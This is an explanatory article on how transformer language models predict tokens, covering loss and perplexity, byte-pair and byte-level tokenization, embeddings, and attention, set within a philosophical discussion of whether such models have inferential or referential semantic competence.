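# How Transformer Language Models Predict the Next Token, and Whether This Explains Their Grasp of Meaning

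## Next-token prediction and what semantic competence means

A generative pre-trained transformer, or GPT, is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It is "generative" because it can produce new text, and "pre-trained" because its makers first train it on a very large body of writing and only then adapt it to particular uses. "Transformer" is the name of the network's design, which researchers at Google published in 2017. OpenAI built the first GPT in 2018, and its chatbot ChatGPT made the technique famous in late 2022. Other companies' chatbots, such as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, work on the same principle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before their release in November 2026, the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and,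 in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

It is hard to determine whether a machine that works by predicting text has any grasp of what the words mean. Answering the question requires a clear account of what the machine computes and a testable definition of "grasp."

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is a word, part of a word, or a short string of bytes. The function outputs a positive probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put its highest probability on "be". To produce a longer passage, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the function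 again on the result.

Working one token at a time sounds like a severe restriction. Mathematically it costs nothing, because the probability of any text splits exactly into next-token probabilities. This is the chain rule:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the four tokens of "The cat sat down":

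| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | sat | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The cat sat | down | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0001, so the model gives this text one chance in ten thousand.

Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicted. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the average of the last column:

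L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here the loss is 9.21 / 4, or about 2.30. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If further training raises the probability of "down" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss falls to 2.13 and the perplexity to about 8.4.

Only the probability of the token that actually came next enters the formula. Because the same words can continue in different ways, a model gets the lowest average loss by matching the true frequencies of the continuations, not by being totally confident in one. Suppose one token follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 after that phrase. An undecided model, at 0.5 and 0.5, has a loss of 0.69, and an overconfident one, at 0.9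 and 0.1, has a loss of 0.76. The best model's loss of 0.61 is the entropy of the text itself, which no predictor can remove.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the same process as training a compressor and points out that prediction and compression are equivalent. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits to store a text, about 13 bits for the four tokens above, so whatever makes text more predictable also makes it shorter to store. A model can lower its loss by learning any regularity that helps it predict text, including spelling, subject–verb agreement, and the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

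### From text to output

Five terms cover most of the arithmetic. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (1, 2); the vectors inside large models are thousands of numbers long. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. For vectors of fixed length it is largest when they point the same way, which makes it a handy measure of match. A weight is an adjustable number by which the network multiplies a value as it passes from one unit to the next, and training consists of adjusting the weights. A layer is one stage of the computation, whose output is the input to the next stage. Softmax turns any list of scores z into probabilities:

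pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token embedding, which is the same in every context. The embeddings, together with some signal of word order, go through a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to the vector at "it". A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to a running vector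 at each position, the residual stream, so the generic vector for "it" becomes a contextual vector, shaped by this sentence. After the last block, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with one vector per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, the raw scores of the candidate next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

### Pretraining and post-training

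The weights start as random numbers. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly takes a batch of text, computes the loss, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower it, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next. The corpus often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code. Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly, but a user who types a question may get back more questions of the same kind.

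Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it on selected pairs of prompts and responses, which teach it the format of a conversation. They then adjust it to favour the kinds of responses that human raters rank higher. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems in fields such as mathematics, where the model writes out long chains of reasoning before its answer. In these last two stages, the model is scored on whole responses rather than on how well it predicts the next token of an existing text. It still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how a document on the internet would continue.

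It is unsettled how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage of training. Pachocki holds that the later methods mostly harness what pretraining has produced. Pretraining is still improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI base models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the figure may not apply to ordinary prose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov held base-model perplexity fixed and asked how fast reasoning models still get better. Among models with downloadable weights, the rate was 52% of the rate at which the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure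 whether this holds for the leading closed models. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good part of recent progress has come from outside next-token pretraining.

### Two ways of being competent with a word

"Understanding" is an awkward word for this dispute because some philosophers take it to imply consciousness and others don't. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by the same two philosophers, instead uses "semantic competence", meaning the abilities and knowledge that allow a speaker to use and interpret the meanings of expressions in a language. The survey divides this competence using a distinction that the Italian philosopher Diego Marconi drew in *Lexical Competence* (1997).

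According to Casati's (1998) review, Marconi's book grew out of his study of language-processing programs in the early 1980s, when he wondered why so many people found it obvious that the programs did not really understand language. His account of what they lacked relies on a distinction he had already stated briefly in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (Marconi, 1995). People's ability to use words rests partly on inferential competence, which is knowing how words relate to other words, and partly on referential competence, which is knowing how words relate to the world through perception.

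People use inferential competence when they hear that there is a cat in the kitchen and conclude that there is an animal in the kitchen, or when they give a synonym, a definition or a translation. They use referential competence in naming, such as seeing a horse and calling it "horse", and in application. For application, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* gives the example of answering "Are there any spoons in the drawer?"

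A person can have inferential competence without referential competence, or the reverse. An armchair zoologist could know everything that follows from "cat" and fail to recognise one, while a cat lover might tell breeds apart at a glance but have little to say about how "cat" relates to other words. Some patients can find synonyms for "cat" but can't say that the thing in front of them is a cat, and others name cats correctly but can't define the word. In *The computational modeling of inferential and referential competence*, Calzavarini and Lieto also cite brain-imaging and cortical-mapping studies which suggest that the two abilities depend on at least partly different regions. These findings don't bear directly on how an artificial network organises its knowledge, but they do mean that a good score on definitions and synonyms is not, by itself, evidence of an ability to connect words with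 things.

In the late 2010s, Calzavarini and Lieto matched inferential competence with symbolic programs and referential competence with neural networks, which were good at recognising images but, in their assessment, could not model taxonomic relations such as a cat being an animal. Text-trained transformers are also neural networks, but their strengths are reversed. They are best at definition, paraphrase and inference, while their referential competence is in doubt.

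How much the missing half would matter is disputed. Marconi thought that a system without referential competence could not count as semantically competent. But *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) argues that models trained only on text have some knowledge of meaning, just as a person can know something about the word "aardvark" without being able to point out an aardvark. The debate still uses Marconi's two terms, and Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the current positions partly by which kind of semantics, inferential or referential, they grant to the models.

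### Competence and performance

Casati was not convinced that adding recognition would be enough, for a reason that applies well beyond recognition. In a thought experiment, Maria, who speaks only Italian, works in a warehouse where orders arrive in Chinese. A manual in Italian tells her which object to hand over for each symbol. It identifies objects by features that happen to set them apart in this warehouse, where chairs are the only red things and dogs are the only animals that wear collars. Someone keeps the manual up to date, so Maria never makes a mistake. Yet it would be odd to say that she knows the Chinese word for "dog", since for all she knows a cat could wear a collar too.

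Maria performs perfectly but lacks competence. Linguists use "performance" for what speakers do with language and "competence" for the knowledge they draw on. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) makes this distinction testable. A competent speaker's performance on a task depends causally on the linguistic properties that matter to the task, and stays the same when other properties change. Maria fails this test because putting a collar on a cat changes her answer.

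The same kind of error is easy to make with language models. A benchmark question may have been in the training data, or a surface pattern may happen to correlate with the right answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. Real models are not such tables. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited. But models may still do well on cases close to their training examples and be unreliable elsewhere.

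To tell whether a model has the knowledge a test is meant to measure or relies on a shortcut, researchers build tests in which the two give different answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", but a model that just matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". Comparing the probabilities of the two verbs over many such sentences shows which rule the predictions follow, at least for sentences of that type. Researchers can also erase the information about singular and plural from the model's internal vectors. If agreement then gets worse, the model was using that information. Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

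In one sense, a full account of the mechanics explains everything about how the models use words, because the weights and the input determine the probabilities, and anyone with enough patience could work them out by hand. But a list of all those multiplications would not show whether a model ranked "are" above "is" competently, because its vectors encoded that "keys" is plural, or relied on some accident of phrasing that happened to give the right answer.

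The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. Some sceptics argue that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, which Millière and Buckner rightly call the redescription fallacy. The argument also leaves out post-training. Rejecting it does not show that any model is competent, however. Experiments on trained models are needed to establish inferential competence. Even a complete set of experiments might not establish referential competence, because philosophers disagree about whether a speaker's words need any link through perception in order to refer to things.

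## How text becomes tokens and vectors

The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is separate from the model. Developers normally build it before training starts, and the model can't change it. The tokenizer gives each token a number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding.

### Byte-pair encoding

Splitting text into whole words leaves gaps, because no word list includes every name, compound and typing error. Single characters cover everything but make sequences very long. Most language models use a compromise called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation software that had trouble with rare words.

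The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats. The demonstration corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of each word, so "low" starts out as l o w ·.

The pair "e s" occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", nine in all. So do "s t" and "t ·", and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it met first. Merging "e" and "s" changes the other counts. For example, "w e" drops from 8 to 2, because the second "e" of "newest" now belongs to "es". The program then counts again, merges "es" with "t", and continues:

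| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

Ten merges on top of the eleven starting symbols give a vocabulary of 21, and the corpus shrinks from 95 symbols to 28. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurs in the corpus, but the program splits it into "low" and "est·", as a linguist would. This split is partly luck, because the algorithm only counts pairs. Its tenth merge produces "wi", which isn't a meaningful part of "widest". The model's later layers then have to combine "low" and "est·" into one meaning.

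Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. Because the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, the tokenizer can represent any text.

Vocabularies have grown a lot since GPT-2, which had 50,257 tokens in 2019. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists open models from October and November 2026 with 115,272 tokens (Domyn Edge), 120,832 (Tencent's Hy4), 204,800 (Mistral's trillion-parameter model) and 248,320 (Nous Research's version of Qwen3.8-27B). A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but the model has to score every token in the vocabulary at every step. In experiments on a model with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Bolmo* that this scoring began to dominate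 the computation when the vocabulary reached between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens.

### What tokens hide

Spelling is the best-known information lost when text becomes tokens. If "strawberry" is encoded as a single number, nothing in the input shows that the word contains three r's. A model has to learn such facts from its training text, for instance from passages that spell words out.

CUTE, a benchmark of character-level tasks, measures how well models do this. Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.9% in tests by Minixhofer and colleagues. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores rose from 69.9% at 200 million parameters to 80.8% at 3 billion in a series of models trained on subword tokens (words and parts of words). The two groups trained their models differently, so their scores aren't comparable, but the rise within the series shows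 that size helps. The leading chatbots are far larger than any of these models. They can also write a word out letter by letter before they answer, which makes each letter a separate token, so hidden spelling makes these tasks harder for them but not impossible. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is not evidence that a model doesn't know what a strawberry is.

Tokenization can also worsen a model's predictions when a prompt ends in a space. In most vocabularies, the space before a word is part of that word's token, so a space at the end of a prompt becomes a separate token. In the training data, that token rarely came just before an ordinary word.

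BPE treats languages unequally because it gives its merges to whatever is frequent in the tokenizer's training text, which is mostly English. Words in other languages are split into more tokens, so a user who pays by the token pays more for the same message, and less text fits into the model's input. Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenizers across 15 languages. GPT-2's produced 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer ones, such as Qwen2.5's and Gemma-2's, brought the ratio below 4. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the exact ratios depend on how one counts words, but the improvement is large. Chiu's measures of tokenizer quality predicted how well a model performed in each language on multilingual benchmarks, but none predicted scores on English benchmarks once Chiu accounted for model size.

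Developers can repair some of this after training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a 2026 project that continued the merges of an existing tokenizer on text in eight Indian languages, adding 32,000 entries to a vocabulary of 131,072. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar expansion, from about 65,000 entries to 128,000. Of the 64,400 old tokens in use, 63,151 remained single tokens, so the model could keep the vectors it had learned for them.

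### Models that work on bytes

A more radical remedy is to drop the tokenizer and use the 256 possible byte values as the vocabulary. This makes the input sequence about four times as long, so the model needs more computation to process it.

Byte models and subword models assign probabilities to different units, so researchers usually compare them in bits per byte, which is −log₂ P of a text divided by its length in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even this measure favours some tokenizers, using untrained models that give every token the same probability. An untrained byte model needs log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with 24,000 tokens needs 14.6 bits per token, which is only 3.2 bits per byte if a token averages 4.5 bytes. This difference comes entirely from the tokenizer. In a set of trained models with different tokenizers,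 bits per byte was also a poor guide to scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and code, with a strongest correlation of −0.30.

Byte models still need more computation to train than BPE models, though the gap narrows with scale. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, found that a byte model needed 7.9 times as much computation as a BPE model to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. They project that the gap will close at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, but this is more than six times their largest training run, so the projection could be far wrong.

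Wang and colleagues found that byte models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models with the same training computation. When they made a subword model pass its text through the same layers four times, most of its disadvantage disappeared. The byte models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come mainly from their extra computation. On CUTE, however, their 3-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.9%, while its subword counterpart scored 80.8%.

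Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte model and a BPE model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. The byte model, which handles bytes in fixed groups of four, needed 4.9% to 9.3% more bits per byte than the BPE model, depending on the kind of text. It also scored lower on a test of factual recall (7.0% against 16.5%), but higher at manipulating characters (53.7% against 40.0%). They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

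Fixed groups of four ignore where words begin and end. H-Net, a design by Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its own boundaries. A small network turns the bytes into vectors, and a routing module compares each vector with the one before it by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two vectors' lengths. This is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The module computes

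p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

and starts a new chunk wherever p is at least 0.5. Only the vectors at these boundaries go on to the large main network. Another small network then turns its output back into predictions for single bytes. All the parts train together, so the boundaries shift to wherever they help prediction.

A two-level H-Net averaged 58.2% on seven benchmarks, against 55.5% for a BPE transformer, with data and computation matched and models of about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters. The lead was much wider on altered text. When the text was in all capitals, the H-Net scored 61.7% on a sentence-completion test and the BPE transformer scored 43.0%, because capitals turn familiar tokens into rare fragments.

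Training a byte model from scratch is expensive, and it has been hard to match the money and data that go into subword models. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted a trained subword model, Olmo 3, into a byte model, Bolmo, for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Bolmo scored 65.5% on multiple-choice science questions, against 66.3% for Olmo 3, and 48.9% on mathematics, against 55.3%. On CUTE, Bolmo scored 78.6%, against 56.9% for Olmo 3. Part of that gain came from training on material written in the style of the test, but Bolmo still outscored a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same material. According to the same researchers, every leading language model still used subword tokens at the end of 2025.

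Byte models can apparently learn word-like units from the statistics of text, without being given word boundaries. The one-level version of H-Net put most of its boundaries at spaces, though it was not instructed to do so. A related model for Persian, described in *H-Net++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025), reached an F1 score of 73.8% (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) against experts' divisions of words into meaningful parts. Even an ordinary byte-level transformer with no chunking mechanism does something similar. Wang and colleagues had one copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, and found that its middle layers drew their information mainly from positions near the ends of words. When they forced 7 of its 28 layers to work on averages over short spans of bytes, its performance barely changed, whereas the same treatment badly damaged a subword model.

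### The embedding matrix

A token's number is only a label, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than like token 40,000. The model therefore uses the number to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In RoBERTa-base, a small transformer from 2019, the table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers in all.

Textbooks often describe the lookup as a multiplication. Write the token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own place, and multiply by the matrix. With a vocabulary of three and vectors of length two, the second token gives

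(0, 1, 0) × [(0.2, 0.9), (0.7, −0.1), (0.4, 0.4)] = (0.7, −0.1)

which is the second row. Like the model's other weights, the rows start out random. "Dog", "dog" and "dog" with a space in front each have a row of their own, and at the start these have nothing in common. If they end up close together, that is because the model has learned to treat them alike.

### A word's company

The idea that usage could place words in this way is older than neural language models. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, the surroundings in which words occur. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share fewer. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The modest form of this distributional hypothesis is only that distribution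 is good evidence of meaning. The claim that meaning consists in distribution needs further argument.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google turned the hypothesis into a fast program, word2vec. One version, called skip-gram, gives each word w a vector v and trains it to predict the words that occur within a few places of w:

P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_k · v_w)

Here u_c is another vector, which the program keeps for the word c as a neighbour, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That sum is slow to compute, so in practice the program instead learns to tell real neighbours from randomly chosen words. If "cat" and "dog" have similar neighbours, their vectors have to produce similar predictions, so training moves the two vectors closer together.

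Word2vec became famous for its analogies. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen", provided the three input words are excluded as answers, as they usually are. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king". Word2vec also tends to give opposites such as "hot" and "cold" similar vectors, because they appear in similar contexts. Each word has only one vector, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have the same vector.

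Transformers deal with that last problem by turning the token embedding into a contextual vector. But if the later layers determine what "bank" means in each sentence, the embedding might not need to contain any meaning at all.

### Are token embeddings placeholders?

Token embeddings in a transformer might be only placeholders, perhaps with some grammatical information, while attention supplies the meaning. This is plausible because RoBERTa-base has only 768 numbers for each token, compared with tens of millions of parameters in the layers above. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tested this possibility. It has a counterpart in the philosophy of language that François Recanati calls "meaning eliminativism", the view that speakers can do without a store of fixed word meanings because what a word means on each occasion can come from elsewhere.

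Researchers sorted the rows of RoBERTa's embedding matrix into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 200 centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. The vectors are the only information the algorithm has about the words.

They read through the clusters and set aside 74 as symbols, word fragments or tiny groups. In some of the others, the words shared only a grammatical feature, such as the ending "-ing". But they list 67 whose words clearly share a meaning or topic, including countries, clothing, body parts, family relations and words for smells. One cluster has "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting" near its centre, and another has "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing". Opposites can also share a cluster, as "sadness" and "excitement" do. This is to be expected of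 vectors that reflect the contexts in which words appear.

Wishful thinking can affect how people interpret clusters, so the researchers added a statistical test. Psychologists have collected people's ratings of thousands of words for pleasantness, concreteness, offensiveness, how much a word's form resembles its meaning, and the age at which people learn it. For each cluster, the test estimates how likely a random draw from all the rated words would be to produce the same spread of ratings. In the "horrible" cluster, 79% of the rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of rated words overall. None of 100,000 random draws came close to being this lopsided.

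| Property | Clusters with an improbable spread of ratings (out of 200) |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of learning | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance of form to meaning | 9 |
| Offensiveness | 6 |

In all, 73 clusters passed for at least one property. The threshold was so strict that chance would produce less than one pass in the whole table. The evidence in the last two rows is still weak. Two of the six clusters for offensiveness contained only one rated word each, and Grindrod and Grindrod suspect that the nine clusters for form and meaning reflect something simpler, such as word length.

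This is strong evidence against the placeholder view, at least for RoBERTa, because grammar alone could hardly sort words by pleasantness. Unlike a GPT, RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. It also uses the same matrix to score candidate words at its output, which may account for some of the grouping. The clusters show only that the information is present. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models require such a store of word meanings, but to support that conclusion, one would have to remove the information and see whether the model got worse.

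The clusters also capture some knowledge that is more about the world than about language. Trump, Obama and Putin share a cluster because all three are politicians, and being a politician is not obviously part of what their names mean.

### How associations form in training

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out mathematically where such groupings come from. They studied a transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers, and whose weights start near zero. Such a model at first gives every token the same probability, 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Training then strengthens the link from token i to token j in proportion to

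B(i, j) = P(i) × (P(j | i) − 1/|V|)

where P(i) is the frequency of i, and P(j | i) is how often j comes right after it. Suppose that the vocabulary has 3,000 words and "ball" follows "red" 5% of the time. The bracket is then about 0.0497 for "ball", and −0.0003 for a word that never follows "red". The first thing the model learns is therefore a table of which tokens follow which.

Two more tables begin to matter as training continues. One scores pairs of tokens by how much the tokens that come before them overlap, so tokens with a high score are roughly interchangeable. In a collection of simple children's stories, it links "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". This table follows Harris's idea and has the same trouble separating opposites. The other table records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, and links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat". The attention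 weights grow from a combination of these tables. They grow later because their formula contains the fourth power of the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the table of successors appears with only the first power.

The theory predicted the weights well in a three-layer model trained on the stories. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35. That is still a perplexity of about 210, so the theory covers a model that has barely begun to predict well. The model also takes in each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the theory explains how associations get into the other weights, not into an embedding matrix.

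Im and colleagues then looked at Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training. Early in training, its internal vectors closely matched the predicted associations in every layer. Later they drifted away, beginning with the earlier layers. The researchers take the drift as a sign of richer knowledge, which is plausible, but they measured only the movement away from the simple statistics, not what the vectors moved towards. Inferential competence certainly requires something richer, because a strong association between "fish" and "pond" does not specify how the two are related, for example that fish live in ponds.

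## How attention moves information between positions

Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information between positions, so anything a model draws from the surrounding text has to pass through it.

Earlier translation programs used attention, usually alongside recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence. In their transformer, any position can read from any other in a single step, and a computer can process all the positions of a training text at once. Their model was a translator, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. GPTs use just the decoder, in which each position reads only from itself and earlier positions.

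### One attention head

An attention head has four matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Call the residual stream at position i xᵢ. The head multiplies it by the first three matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q  kᵢ = xᵢ W_K  vᵢ = xᵢ W_V

To update position i, the head compares its query with the key at every position j up to and including i, which gives a score for each:

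sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_k

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by W_O to bring it back to the length of the residual stream, and adds it there:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + (Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

Textbooks usually write the middle steps for all positions at once:

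Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so the entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ. M is the causal mask, a table with 0 where j ≤ i and −∞ elsewhere. Softmax works on each row separately.

This invented example uses the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", cut down to the three tokens "keys", "the" and "cabinet". The next word should be "are", so the information that the subject is plural has to reach the position of "cabinet". The residual stream has six numbers. The third is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, the fourth marks an article, and the last two are still empty. W_K picks out the first two numbers, and W_V picks out the third and fourth. W_Q adds the first two together and puts a zero after the sum, which gives the query (2, 0) at "cabinet".

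| Token | Residual stream | Key | Value | Scaled score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| the | (0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.05 |
| cabinet | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.19 |

The dot products of the query with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives the scaled scores. Their exponentials are 16.92, 1 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is

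0.77 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 1) + 0.19 × (−1, 0) = (0.58, 0.05)

W_O places these two numbers in the empty slots, so the vector at "cabinet" becomes (1, 1, −1, 0, 0.58, 0.05). The vector still marks "cabinet" as singular, but its fifth slot now holds a positive number, which later layers can use to rank "are" above "is". In a real model, a single slot usually has no such clear meaning. Real models also rescale each vector to a standard length before the head uses it, and they add a positional encoding, because the mask is the only part of the formula so far that depends on word order.

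Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with d_k, the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical score therefore has a magnitude of about 8. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight nearly 3,000 times the other. When weights are this uneven, small changes to the scores barely affect the output, which slows training. Dividing by √d_k reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7.

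The mask has no effect on the last token, since everything else comes before it. It does affect the others. All three positions in the example happen to have the query (2, 0), so the mask alone explains why the rows of this table differ:

| Reading from | Weight on "keys" | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| cabinet | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

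### Where to read and what to write

W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, and W_V and W_O affect only what a position passes on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits a head into the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines where the head reads, and the product W_V W_O, which determines what it writes when it reads from a given position. In the example, "keys" contributes the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) to any position that reads it, and the reading position affects only how much of that vector it receives.

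The split can cause errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. A head that reads from "in" back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep it in mind". The same head can read from "at" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay", as in "keep it at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it raises both words in both places, and the model gives too much probability to "keep it in bay". Larger models have other components that can correct such errors, but Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much of the problem remains in those models.

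A position can receive a large attention weight and contribute almost nothing to a head's output if its value vector is small. Understanding a head therefore requires looking at both its attention weights and its value vectors.

### Many heads and many layers

A single head produces one weighted average at each position. If it has to bring in both whether the subject is singular or plural and the topic of the paragraph, the two get averaged together. Each layer therefore has several heads with their own matrices. The original transformer had a residual stream of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of length 64, which took about the same total computation as one full-width head. Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's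 result by its own W_O and adding up the products, so each head in a layer adds to the residual stream independently of the others.

Very small attention heads work worse than larger ones. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters that split the same total width among different numbers of heads. Perplexity was 10.1 with 32 heads of width 128 and 10.7 with 512 heads of width 8.

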